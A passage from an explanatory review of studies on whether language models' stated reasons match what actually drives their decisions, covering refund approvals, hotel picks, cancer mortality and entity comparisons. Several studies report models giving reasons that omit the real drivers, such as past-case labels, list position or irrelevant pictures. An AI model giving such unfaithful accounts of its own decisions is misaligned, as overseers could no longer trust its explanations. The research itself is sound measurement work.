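The models' answers matched the measured direction for between 25% and 57% of features on average, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 33% for guessing. AlMarri and his co-authors suggest that the answers reflected associations with words such as "cash" and "profit" rather than how the models used the data. Their evidence is indirect, and they propose replacing the feature names with neutral codes to reduce the effect. The models also predicted poorly, with average AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64, so there may not have been much consistent behaviour for them to describe.

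*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) comes nearest to testing the effect of a category label. The researchers had 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and several much smaller ones, recommend one of five invented hotels and give a short reason. They randomly varied each hotel's guest rating, price, number of reviews, position in the list and chain membership, among other features, so they could estimate each feature's effect from the difference it made to the average recommendation rate. A guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised the rate by 31.6 percentage points, while belonging to a chain lowered it by 1.8 points.

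The researchers converted these effects into shares of the total and compared them with the reasons the models gave. Chain affiliation accounted for 2.0% of the measured influence, yet one model mentioned it in up to 55% of its reasons. List position accounted for 4.1%, but no model mentioned it in more than 0.7% of its reasons. Using the categories in the earlier warehouse table, affiliation looks like a superficial justification for choices driven by other features, and position looks like concealed superficial matching. The hotels' names, which the researchers had picked to be neutral, also had a small but statistically clear effect.

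The contrast for chain affiliation is less sharp than it looks from those two numbers, because the 55% is for the model that mentioned affiliation most, while the 2.0% is an average over all twelve models. An average can also hide effects that differ between cases. Belonging to a chain counted against a hotel when the traveller cared about sustainability, but made no detectable difference for a business traveller. A model can also mention chain affiliation in its reason without treating it as decisive. Every hotel was "near the city center", so the study has no evidence about region. Two of the three researchers disclose that they work for a company in the hotel business.

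Still, people expect a feature like a chain label to matter, and at least one model cited it far more often than its average influence would justify. Few people would expect a label border to matter, so models have no similar reason to cite one. The prompts also contained no past cases. If a prompt had included three failed drugs that all had thick label borders, the models might have given more weight to borders. A fair test of districts would need past cases of that kind.

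### Whether models can report the weights they use

Freedman and Toni asked for one attribute per decision. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to use weights the researchers had chosen, then asked for the weight on every attribute. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by continuing the models' training on 5,000 choices by 100 characters. One character, Macbeth, was shopping for a condo. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training examples never included the weights.

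The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the models' new choices. The fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the characters' tastes. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reports correlated with the fitted weights at .54 and .50, which means they accounted for 29% and 25% of the variation in the weights. For versions of the models without the training, the correlations were .10 and −.01, so ordinary assumptions about condos can't explain the result.

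When the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, the correlations rose to .74 and .75. The correlations rose even for new characters whose tastes the models had to assume for themselves, from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. For comparison, Plunkett and his co-authors put the best result for people at about .80, from work by Morris and colleagues on choices such as which home to rent.

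The .46 and .40 probably matter most to an insurer using an ordinary model, because they concern weights that nobody deliberately trained in. They are also the easiest figures to explain away, because a model that assumes people like large condos will choose large ones and report that size matters, even if it has no access to how it made the choice.

Accurate reports about the trained weights also don't prove that a model observes its own decisions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on Macbeth's choices could also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls theirs the most carefully controlled positive result in the field but leaves open the same possibility, that the models retrieve a stored description of themselves. This would matter for retrieved cases, because a stored description might cover a model's general attitude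 to districts but could hardly cover the effect of three flooded warehouses that the model is encountering for the first time.

In a follow-up, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the training on Qwen3 models of several sizes to examine when the accurate reports appear. They measured faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasons match what drove the choice, as the correlation between the reported and fitted weights. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to make the choices long before it could accurately report what drove them.

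| Training steps | Fitted weights against intended weights | Reported weights against fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

The smaller models also learned to choose well, but none learned to report the new weights accurately. Reports from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions even correlated negatively with the fitted weights. The researchers have no settled explanation for this.

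The researchers suggest that the delay arises because a model may be able to report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the parts that put things into words to use it. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and in the later, more accurate version of the large model, the learned preferences took effect five or six layers earlier. An experiment on the 14-billion-parameter model also fits this idea. The model couldn't report its weights accurately when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but its reports were markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

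Atkinson and colleagues also compared which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for models that did not. The two groups' scores overlap, so the measure cannot show whether a particular model reports accurately, and the researchers tested it on only one model family. In another family, Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model learned to report accurately without the long delay. Even so, an insurer that fine-tunes a small model on past underwriting decisions could get good decisions without accurate reports of what drove them.

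### Fitting a formula to written reasons

Most real files are free text, not a set of four ratings. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) gets the features from the language model's own explanations. A model compares two items and lists the features on which they differ, marking which item is stronger on each. A second model call merges different wordings of the same feature ("good grammar", "few grammatical errors") into a shared list. A statistical formula then combines all the comparisons into a score for each item on each feature.

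To test the method against a known answer, the researchers generated 200 cover letters with 16 relevant features built in, such as years of experience and level of education. The method recovered all 16, while a strong model that read the whole set at once recovered 13. The method cost $3.45 and the strong model cost $0.26, but spending about $3.45 on repeated scoring of the strong model's features did not recover the missing three.

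A variant of the method audits a model's decisions. The model first picks the better of two items and then cites the qualities on which the winner is ahead. The formula has two parts:

P(first item wins) = σ(sum of the score gaps + β)

P(feature k cited) = σ(winner's lead on k + γk)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β is the model's preference for the item in first position. The term γk measures how readily the model cites feature k regardless of the items. If the items were warehouses and the feature was the district, γ would separate a general tendency to mention districts from a tendency to mention them when they differ.

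Arnaudo and his co-authors tried this with four language models on two collections of 100 student essays, with 2,000 comparisons in each. On comparisons not used to fit the formula, its squared error in predicting the verdicts was 72% to 85% lower than that of a forecast that always gave the average rate. In predicting which features a model would cite as reasons, using the essays' scores reduced the error by only 3% to 23% compared with a forecast based on how often the model cites each feature in general. The citations did depend on the essays, but a large part of what looks like a specific reason may reflect only the model's general tendency to cite certain features.

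Position mattered too. The fitted β reached a magnitude of 2.6 for one model, so given two essays of equal score, that model would pick the one in its preferred position 93% of the time.

The audit cannot show whether the reasons are faithful, because the same scores have to explain both the verdicts and the citations. Suppose a model rejects warehouses because they are in a certain district but always cites poor drainage. Those warehouses would get low scores for "drainage", the formula would predict the verdicts well, and the district would never appear. To catch this, an investigator needs a feature whose value is known independently of the model's words, as in the invented profiles or in tests that plant a cue and check whether the explanation mentions it.

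### From invented profiles to real files

A fitted driver is still an inference, and it is easier to draw from invented profiles than from an insurer's records. In the invented profiles, good drainage turns up as often in bad districts as in good ones. In real records, features go together. If every warehouse in the bad district stands on low ground and every warehouse elsewhere stands on high ground, the two differences always have the same value, d, and the formula contains

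b1 × d + b2 × d = (b1 + b2) × d

Only the sum of the coefficients affects the predictions. Coefficients of 0.9 for ground and 0 for district fit the choices exactly as well as 0 and 0.9, however many records of this kind the insurer has.

The formula also has to include a term for the driver. In the hotel study, a formula without a term for list position would have missed the effect of position, which was larger than that of chain affiliation. The form of the formula matters less, at least for the simple profiles. Freedman and Toni fitted two more flexible versions, one of which let a two-grade difference count for more or less than twice a one-grade difference. These gave the same driver as the original formula in 96% and 92.5% of cases.

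The models tested were small, and larger ones may identify the drivers of their decisions more accurately. GPT-5-mini named the driver more often than GPT-5-nano in every theme, with and without reasoning. The reports might equally become less accurate on longer, messier files, which contain more candidate features. Identifying the driver also doesn't show whether the decision was good, since a model can weigh attributes consistently and still choose against its own estimate of the risk.

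None of these studies put retrieved cases in the prompt, which is the biggest gap for the insurer's question. A researcher could include them with the same method by adding a term for the number of flooded cases in the prompt that share warehouse A's district, minus the number that share B's. With the risk factors also in the formula, the coefficient on that term would estimate how far a shared district moves the choice. The researcher would have to vary the retrieved cases as well as the warehouses.

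## Experiments that change the retrieved cases

A researcher can test how retrieved cases affect a decision by running a swap test on the cases while keeping the new item fixed. The researcher should edit the facts and the recorded outcome of a case separately, because a model might copy the outcome without weighing the facts, or respond to the facts regardless of the outcome.

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on refund, warranty and claim requests. With help from an AI assistant, they paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's and Apple's, into five or six numbered criteria each and wrote 310 requests. Their main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, decided each request four times with no past cases in the prompt. They kept the 65 requests that it approved between 25% and 75% of the time.

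Effects are easier to see in close calls. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge code, forum comments and meals after a run of earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier verdicts shifted the next one in the same direction by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much on items where the model was already uncertain. An insurer should therefore expect smaller effects on clear-cut files. But the 65 requests were less finely balanced than intended. When DeepSeek decided them 34 more times, only 24 stayed between 25% and 75%, and labels moved its decisions about as much on the other 41 as on those 24.

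### Changing labels and facts separately

For each request, the researchers wrote six near-copies, each with one to five fields changed. Under the policy, the three stronger copies should be approved and the three weaker ones denied. In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. In one stronger copy, the flat had no hot water at all in winter, and in one weaker copy, the shower head sprayed slightly to one side.

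The model saw three copies at a time, either all stronger or all weaker. The three copies either had the same label or had no label. The model decided the hot-water request six times in each condition.

| Past cases in the prompt | Approvals out of 6 |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Weaker, labelled DENY | 0 |
| Weaker, labelled APPROVE | 6 |
| Weaker, no labels | 6 |
| Stronger, no labels | 0 |

The model also gave a one-sentence reason each time. When shown weaker cases with APPROVE labels, it wrote that the hot water was an advertised amenity that did not function. When shown stronger cases with no labels, it wrote that the problem was a minor inconvenience. Both reasons use the policy's terms without mentioning the past cases, so a reader would not guess that the past cases had determined the decision. These are single examples, and the study doesn't count how often reasons mention past cases.

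Yao and colleagues define two measures. The label effect L is the approval rate with APPROVE labels minus the rate with DENY labels, averaged over the stronger and the weaker cases. The facts contrast F is the approval rate with stronger unlabelled cases minus the rate with weaker unlabelled ones. The table shows DeepSeek's approval rates over all 65 requests, each based on 390 decisions. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 51.5%.

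| Labels on the three cases | Stronger cases | Weaker cases |
|---|---|---|
| DENY | 6.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| APPROVE | 40.0% | 76.7% |

From these figures:

L = ((40.0 − 6.4) + (76.7 − 32.1)) / 2 = 39.1 points

F = 34.6 − 58.5 = −23.9 points

(The published F is −23.8, presumably because of rounding.) Decisions shift towards the retrieved cases' labels but away from the outcome their facts support, so a request is less likely to be approved when it appears beside cases that deserve approval.

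The highest and lowest rates both come from mislabelled cases. Consistency favours approving a request if a weaker one was approved before, and refusing it if a stronger one was refused. Lawyers reason from precedent in this way, and DeepSeek's rates of 76.7% and 6.4% fit this reasoning. Following a label is therefore not always superficial, because the model may have compared the facts first. But the prompt told the model to apply the written criteria, and a past decision that contradicts them should count for little.

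The correctly labelled cases produced 40.0% and 32.1%, both well below the 51.5% without cases. Even an error-free archive would have made DeepSeek refuse more of these requests.

### Which models follow the labels

The researchers repeated the test on three Claude models from Anthropic and three GPT models from OpenAI, with a small, a medium and a large model from each company. They also wrote a second set of near-copies, called same-rule variants, which change only the facts relevant to the criterion that made the request a close call. In the first set, a stronger case often qualified under a different criterion, as when the Airbnb host cancelled the stay. Parentheses in the table mark effects that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

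| Model | L, first set | L, same rule | F, first set | F, same rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | (−4.4) | (−3.6) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (middle) | (+3.8) | (+2.3) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
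| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | (−3.1) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Four of the seven models (DeepSeek, Haiku, Sonnet and Luna) follow the labels. The two largest don't, and Sol moved slightly away from the labels with the same-rule variants. Labels can still affect individual requests when their average effect is near zero. With the same-rule variants, APPROVE labels made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20.

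The last column shows that past cases do influence the best models. With no labels, replacing weaker same-rule cases with stronger ones cut Opus's approvals by 40.5 points and Sol's by 41.0, the largest facts contrasts in the study.

Telling DeepSeek about the problem helped only partly. In a separate run, a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that decisions should follow the written criteria reduced its label effect from 39.0 points to 21.8, while a direct instruction not to rely on recorded decisions reduced it to 29.1. In a test on six fictional policies, letting the model reason before it answered lowered the effect from 55.1 points to 37.5.

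### How close a case has to be

A near-copy shares almost everything with the new request, so these results don't show which shared features matter. To narrow this down, the researchers gave DeepSeek the near-copies of another, randomly chosen request under the same policy, which they call donor cases. The label effect fell from 39.6 points with a request's own near-copies to 6.3 with donor cases, and the smaller effect could be due to chance.

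Donor cases share the organisation and its rules with the new request but few of the details. Being in the same broad category therefore gave a case's label little weight. This is weak evidence against the idea that three floods in a district would be enough to rule out warehouse A, because the test never compared donor cases with cases from a different policy. A policy is also an odd substitute for a district, since all the requests under a policy have it in common and it can't be a reason to choose one over another.

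In practice, a retriever picks the cases by looking for close matches. The researchers put all 780 near-copies in a store, 12 for each request, and had a keyword search return the three best matches from the same policy. For 61 of the 65 requests, all three were the request's own near-copies. The researchers then repeated the search with each request's own near-copies removed.

| Cases in the prompt | DeepSeek's label effect |
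|---|---|
| Random donor's near-copies | +6.3 |
| Best matches, own near-copies removed | +25.1 |
| Own near-copies, fixed set | +39.6 |
| Best matches from the full store | +71.0 |

The rows come from different runs and differ in more than similarity, but they suggest that a label influences the decision more when its case is more similar to the new one, as we would expect from the copying effect in earlier work on in-context learning. An insurer's archive is unlikely to hold many near-copies of a given warehouse, so the second row is probably the best guide to ordinary use.

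To measure the damage from bad records, the researchers flipped every label in the store. DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the flipped labels, or 15.6 points without near-copies of the request. They detected no such shift for Opus or Sol.

A model that moves towards a wrong label doesn't necessarily make a wrong decision, so three annotators read the policies and agreed on answers for 40 of the requests. The policy doesn't directly settle 35 of these, so their agreed answers are only a consensus. Flipping the labels lowered DeepSeek's agreement with the annotators by 23.9 points. For Opus and Sol, the drop came from retrieval itself, as even correctly labelled cases lowered their agreement by 19.7 and 15.4 points, respectively, compared with no cases. Without past cases, Sol matched the annotators in 94.9% of its decisions.

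### Why better cases lead to fewer approvals

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the facts contrast. The first, which they call discriminative inference, is that the model compares the request with the stronger cases and identifies what the request lacks, whether or not the policy makes that decisive. For example, the guest had some hot water, while the guests in the stronger cases had none. The second is a contrast bias, in which strong cases raise the standard for approval, so ten minutes of hot water seems a minor complaint compared with a flat with no water.

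DeepSeek's facts contrast was nearly the same on requests that the annotators would deny (−25.0 points) and those they would approve (−24.6). One might expect a larger effect on requests that should be denied if the model were detecting real shortcomings. The similarity doesn't settle the matter, because discriminative inference allows the model to rely on a difference that is irrelevant to the policy, which it could do in either group.

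The donor test may slightly favour contrast bias. F was still −16.7 points with unlabelled donor cases, although a case about a different problem provides less information about what this request lacks. Stronger cases from an unrelated policy would make a clearer test, because they would leave little to compare point by point, while any general increase in the standard applied to the request should remain.

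Either explanation counts against a simple account of the warehouse problem. Three badly exposed warehouses in A's district, retrieved without their outcomes, could make A look safe by comparison, in which case the shared district would help A rather than hurt it.

The study has limits for this use. The researchers wrote the requests and past cases, and they chose the requests because they were difficult for DeepSeek, though they may not have been for the other models. Each decision in the study also concerns a single request, whereas the insurer compares two options.

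### Similar patients and random patients

Unlike refund decisions, medical predictions can be checked against a later outcome. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about past patients helps a model predict which cancer patients will die within 90 days of leaving hospital. Their records came from one hospital in Boston and covered 11 types of cancer. The final test used 5,666 records, and 912 of those patients died.

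The main model, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read each patient's discharge summary and chose between one word for survival and another for death. Its risk score was the probability it gave to the word for death divided by the total probability it gave to both words. Some versions of the prompt put five past patients' summaries, each with its outcome, before the current patient's summary.

Zhan and colleagues were re-examining a method from Anil and colleagues, who had reported that including similar patients in the prompt improved such predictions, most clearly for a type of brain tumour. Comparing a prompt that contains similar patients with one that contains none usually changes the wording of the question, the presence of examples and the similarity of those examples all at once. To separate these effects, Zhan and colleagues added a version with five random patients and a version with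 the same wording but no examples. The figures are averages over the 11 cancers. AUROC here measures how well the risk scores rank patients who died above survivors.

| Prompt | AUROC | Accuracy | Patients predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note alone, original wording | 0.828 | 46.9% | 69% |
| Note alone, matched wording | 0.858 | 75.1% | 36% |
| Five random patients | 0.809 | 82.7% | 18% |
| Five similar patients | 0.818 | 82.8% | 18% |

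Someone who saw only the accuracy figures in the first and last rows would think that similar patients had transformed the predictions. The third row shows that random patients did the same. For ranking patients by risk, similar patients beat random ones by 0.006, which is too little to distinguish from zero, and did worse than the note alone by 0.034. (These two differences give more weight to cancers with more precise results, so they don't exactly match the averages in the table.)

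Accuracy rose because the model predicted death less often. An invented example with 100 warehouses, 16 of which will flood, shows how this can happen.

| Warehouses flagged | Floods caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 12 | 24 | 72% |
| 18 | 8 | 10 | 82% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 84% |

When floods are rare, a model gains accuracy by flagging fewer buildings, even if it misses more of the floods. Flagging fewer buildings does not affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores and uses no cut-off between "flood" and "dry".

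The results on the hospital data were much the same. Predicting survival for every patient would have been 83.6% accurate, slightly better than the model when shown similar patients. Moving the cut-off on the note-alone scores could also raise accuracy to 86.5% without any examples. That rule predicted death for only 9% of patients, so it would be a poor way to decide who needs an early follow-up. The examples did bring the share of predicted deaths close to the true 16%, which has some value, but they made the model worse at telling which patients were in danger.

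### What the examples displaced

 To see how the examples entered the answer, Zhan and colleagues fitted this formula to the model's scores, with every quantity on a standard scale:

log-odds of death with examples = b1 × log-odds from the note alone + b2 × number of deaths among the examples

If the examples did not change the model's reading of the note, b1 would be 1 and b2 would be 0. With similar patients, b1 was 0.55 and b2 was 0.43, so the answer depended almost as much on the deaths shown in the examples as on the patient's own note. Some of that could be legitimate, since similar patients' outcomes are evidence. But b2 was still 0.17 with random patients, whose outcomes are not evidence. This is the clearest sign that the displayed outcomes moved the answer whoever the patient was, much as labels did for DeepSeek.

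Retrieval did find informative patients. The share of deaths among the five similar patients, used as a risk score without a language model, had an AUROC of 0.72. But the model could reach 0.86 from the note alone, so it was relying less on better evidence and more on worse evidence. An insurer makes the same mistake if it marks A down for its district despite having the surveyor's report on the ground.

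Zhan and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing part of the data, and they note that prompt length could also explain the loss. Five extra summaries lengthened the prompt from about 2,700 tokens (word fragments) to about 16,000, and models use long prompts less reliably. When the researchers replaced every note with a short summary, the loss from similar patients shrank from 0.034 to 0.007, which fits both explanations. They did not test a prompt padded with text that contained no outcomes, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

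The first result, that similarity adds nothing, holds only for the original retriever. With a better retriever that used a newer embedding model, the model ranked risk better when given similar patients than random ones, by 0.021, but still worse than when given the note alone, by 0.019. Examples hurt a larger model, Qwen3-32B, less than the small one, but it also did best with the note alone, and it did slightly worse with similar patients than with random ones.

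These results all come from one hospital and one family of models. Discharge summaries are also unusually informative, and some record that the patient is going to a hospice. Similar cases may help more when the new item's file contains little information, which could be one reason Anil and colleagues saw better results.

The only other comparison with random examples here is much smaller. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, gave three models worked examples before questions about 36 textbook patients. The most similar examples did not consistently beat random ones. But they set aside only about 30% of the cases as examples, so the search had at most about eleven to choose from, and the "most similar" ones may not have been very similar.

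### Format features and topical features

Researchers also use "spurious" for features of a document's presentation, which are quite different from a misleading district. In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed how a retrieved document looked while trying to preserve what it said, then checked whether a model still answered a factual question correctly. Their changes included simplifying the language, reordering the sentences, converting the document to a web format, and adding a date or a link.

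Overall accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, so answers have to be compared item by item. Mistral-7B, a small model, was given questions it could answer from memory, along with a document that contained the answer. Simplifying the document without changing its facts left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 73.0% before and 73.4% after. But about one answer in seven changed in correctness, with 7.3% going from right to wrong and 7.7% from wrong to right.

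A format feature like this has no bearing on the answer, so any response to it is an error. A district is a topical feature, part of the document's subject matter, and may be evidence. A model could ignore format and still give districts far too much weight, or the reverse. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because a link to a document's source can affect how much to trust the document, and the researchers note that a date can matter for some questions.

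A study of generated data comes closer to topical features. Recasens and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, put between 20 and 80 example records in a prompt and had models produce new ones. As the share of a gender or racial group in the examples rose, its share in the new records rose linearly, and the link was stronger with more examples. The models clearly picked up on the groups in the examples, but their task was to produce similar records, not to choose between two options or estimate a risk.

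### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes a shared region while keeping the risk factors fixed. The warehouse example can serve as the design for a study that does. The prompt describes A and B and gives each building's flood chance from a survey that already takes its district into account. It also includes three past cases, all flooded, and a note that the archive records only floods. The district then adds nothing to the estimate, and the three labels should hardly change it.

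The first swap changes only the district named in the three cases, from A's to B's. The second keeps the districts the same and swaps the ground under the two warehouses, along with their flood chances. A flood would still cause 2 million in damage at A and 1.5 million at B.

| District of the flooded cases | Ground | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, B | Choice by risk | Choice by district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
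| A's | A high, B low | 10,000 | 30,000 | A | B |
| B's | A high, B low | 10,000 | 30,000 | A | A |
| A's | A low, B high | 40,000 | 7,500 | B | B |
| B's | A low, B high | 40,000 | 7,500 | B | A |

The district effect is the rate of choosing A when the floods are in B's district minus the rate when they are in A's, averaged over the two arrangements of the ground. The risk effect is the rate of choosing A when it is on high ground minus the rate when it is on low ground, averaged over the two districts. A model that only calculates would have a district effect of 0 and a risk effect of 100 points, and these values would be reversed for a model that only matches districts.

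Most models would probably fall between these extremes, and a threefold difference in expected loss may make the choice too easy. The researcher should therefore vary the damage figures until the two losses are nearly equal. This would also show how much the shared district affects the choice. If a model is equally likely to pick either warehouse when A's expected loss is 20,000 and B's is 30,000, the shared district has the same effect as adding 10,000 to A's loss.

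Any edit to a prompt can change an answer, so the swaps need a baseline. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that a model's answer changed 14.9% of the time. When they only reworded a sentence, the answer changed 14.1% of the time, and the difference between the two rates could be chance. As a baseline for the warehouse test, the researcher could reword the past cases without changing any facts, altering about as many words as the district swap does. Measuring the direction of the changes, as the district effect does, also helps because random changes tend to cancel out. Opposite shifts can cancel out too, as with Opus, so the researcher should report both the direction and the total number of changed choices.

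The retrieved cases also need controls. Using three flooded warehouses from a third district would show how the floods affect the decision when neither option shares their location, and using randomly chosen cases would show the effect of the retriever's selection. The researcher should repeat the test with "dry" labels and with no labels, since unlabelled cases can push a decision in the opposite direction. Inventing district names and swapping them between A and B across trials would prevent anything the model has read about real places from affecting the results.

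Each answer should include a choice and a short reason. The researcher can then record whether the reason mentions the district, the past cases or the expected losses, and compare this with how the swaps affected the choice. If the model cites A's district just as often in the third-district version, where the floods happened somewhere else, it is probably citing districts out of habit rather than because of the shared location.

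## Choices that go against the model's own numbers

Suppose a model rejects warehouse A after reading about three floods in A's district. A swap test can show that the district affected the choice, but not whether the model also misjudged the risk. The model may have got A's expected loss wrong and chosen sensibly based on that estimate, or it may have rejected A even though it could have given the right figure. Better flood data could fix the first problem but not the second.

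Researchers can tell the two apart by asking for the estimate and the choice in separate conversations, so that neither answer influences the other. The table covers the case where A really has the lower expected loss.

| Lower loss, by the model's estimate | Model picks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | The choice followed the estimate, or a cue that agreed with it |
| A | B | Something other than the estimate decided the choice |
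| B | B | The estimate is wrong and the choice may have followed it |
| B | A | The choice is right, but not because of the estimate |

Some disagreements between a model's estimates and its choices will occur by chance. If each favours A in 80% of conversations and the two are independent, they will disagree 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). A researcher therefore has to show that the disagreements go in the direction of a particular cue.

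### Rivers, mountains and peppers

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared models' numerical estimates with their choices between pairs for ten kinds of things, including rivers, mountains, cities and chilli peppers. They tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To get a model's number for a river's length, for example, they asked in three wordings and kept the answer the model gave with the most confidence. They separately asked which of two rivers was longer or shorter, using six wordings and both orders of the names, for a total of twelve versions per pair.

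The models' numbers ranked the pairs correctly much more often than their direct choices did. The smallest models chose barely better than chance. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had more accurate numbers than some much bigger models but chose less accurately, so knowing more facts can't explain the bigger models' advantage. (One scoring rule flatters the numbers a little: if an answer contained several, the researchers counted the one closest to the truth.)

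Lehmann and colleagues then looked at cues that might explain the choices: the order of the names, each item's popularity as measured by page views, and its association with words such as "longest" or "shortest". The association score came from word vectors, which reflect the words that tend to appear near a given word in text. Jalapeño scores as "hotter" than Pepper X on this measure, although Pepper X is about 155 times as hot.

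Popularity and association are often useful proxies. In 68% of the pairs of countries, the more popular country also had more people. For chemical elements the figure was only 24%, because familiar elements such as hydrogen and carbon are light. To separate the cues from knowledge, the researchers picked a subset of pairs in which every combination of the three cues and the model's own numbers, each either favouring the right answer or not, was equally common. They measured each effect with a risk ratio:

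risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer / accuracy when it favours the wrong one

| Cue | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of the names | Almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B |
| Popularity | About 1.10 to 1.25 |
| Association with words for size | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | About 1.5 for the largest models |

A ratio of 2 means that the model was right twice as often when the correct item was in the position the model preferred. Order, the only one of the three cues that carries no information, was the strongest cue for every model, and it mattered more than the model's own numbers for most small and mid-sized models.

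The researchers next tested whether a model's numbers or the cues better predict its choices. They fitted a logistic regression to the choices, much as in the studies of fitted attribute weights, but included only popularity, association and the usual constant for position. The regression's average accuracy ranged from 59% to 70%, depending on the model. It predicted the smallest models' choices better than the rule that a model always follows its own numbers. That rule was more accurate for the larger models, though the regression remained competitive.

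The comparison slightly favoured the regression, because it was fitted to the model's past choices while the numbers rule was fixed. A formula that included both the cues and the numbers would be a fairer test. Still, a few facts that require no knowledge of heights or lengths predicted many of the small models' answers.

A model can give different estimates of the same quantity on different occasions, so a choice that contradicts one estimate may be based on another. When asked for each height separately, Qwen3-32B gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for Grand Colombier, which would make Grand Colombier lower. When the researchers asked which mountain was lower and let the model reason first, it gave about 1,482 metres for Mount Davis and 1,547 for Grand Colombier, and answered Mount Davis. That answer contradicts the separate estimates but agrees with the ones in the reasoning.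 It is also correct, since the real heights are 979 and 1,534 metres.

Lehmann and colleagues also compared choices that only the numbers could explain with choices that only the cues could explain. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between the two estimates was on average about 0.79 standard deviations larger when the choice followed the numbers than when it followed the cues. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the difference was about 0.04. The larger models' estimates were also more accurate and more stable across wordings when the models followed them. The researchers conclude that large models rely on their numbers selectively, when the numbers are reliable, and that falling back on popularity otherwise may be rational.

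A simpler process could produce much the same pattern without any switching between strategies. If a model always compared two rough estimates, its choices would match its recorded numbers more often when the numbers were far apart. The small models don't show this pattern, so they seem to make less use of what they know.

Letting all three sizes of Qwen3 reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and their agreement with their own numbers by nearly as much. The effects of all three cues became negligible in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions, but order still had a decisive, though weaker, effect in the 1.7-billion-parameter version. Agreement stayed well short of 100%, partly because the models sometimes seemed to settle on an answer before recalling any figures.

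### Irrelevant pictures and a risky stock

The cue in the entity comparisons could be a proxy for the answer, but *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) used a cue unrelated to the outcome. Over six rounds, eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A "good" stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a "bad" one had a 25% chance. The models didn't know which kind they had, but they saw the stock's result after every choice and could learn from it.

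Before each choice, the model saw a picture and described the memories it brought to mind. The pictures ranged from marriage proposals to crying athletes, and human volunteers had rated how positive each one was. The instructions said that the picture was unrelated to the investment. After the choice and the stock's result, the model estimated the probability that the stock was good.

Bayes' rule gives the correct probability. A good stock and a bad one are equally likely at first. Each gain triples the odds that the stock is good and each loss divides them by three, so after n results of which k were gains:

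P(good) = 1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k))

After two gains and one loss, the odds that the stock is good are 3:1, so P(good) is 75%. The stock's expected payoff is 10 × P(good) − 5 dollars, here $2.50, which is slightly less than the bond's $3. The stock becomes the better choice when P(good) exceeds 80%. One more gain raises the odds to 9:1, P(good) to 90% and the expected payoff to $4, so a model that maximizes expected payoff should then switch to the stock.

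The models' stated probabilities stayed close to this benchmark, averaging 49% against a correct 50%, but their choices changed with the pictures. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups from most negative to most positive and found that each step up raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points but changed the stated probability by only 0.03 points. The paper's headline figure of 16.8 points comes from multiplying 1.68 by ten. There are only nine steps from the first group to the tenth, so about 15 points is a better estimate of the full range.

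Pictures about financial markets had the largest effect, but pictures of sport and weather also shifted the choices. Two older models by other developers, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, gave similar results.

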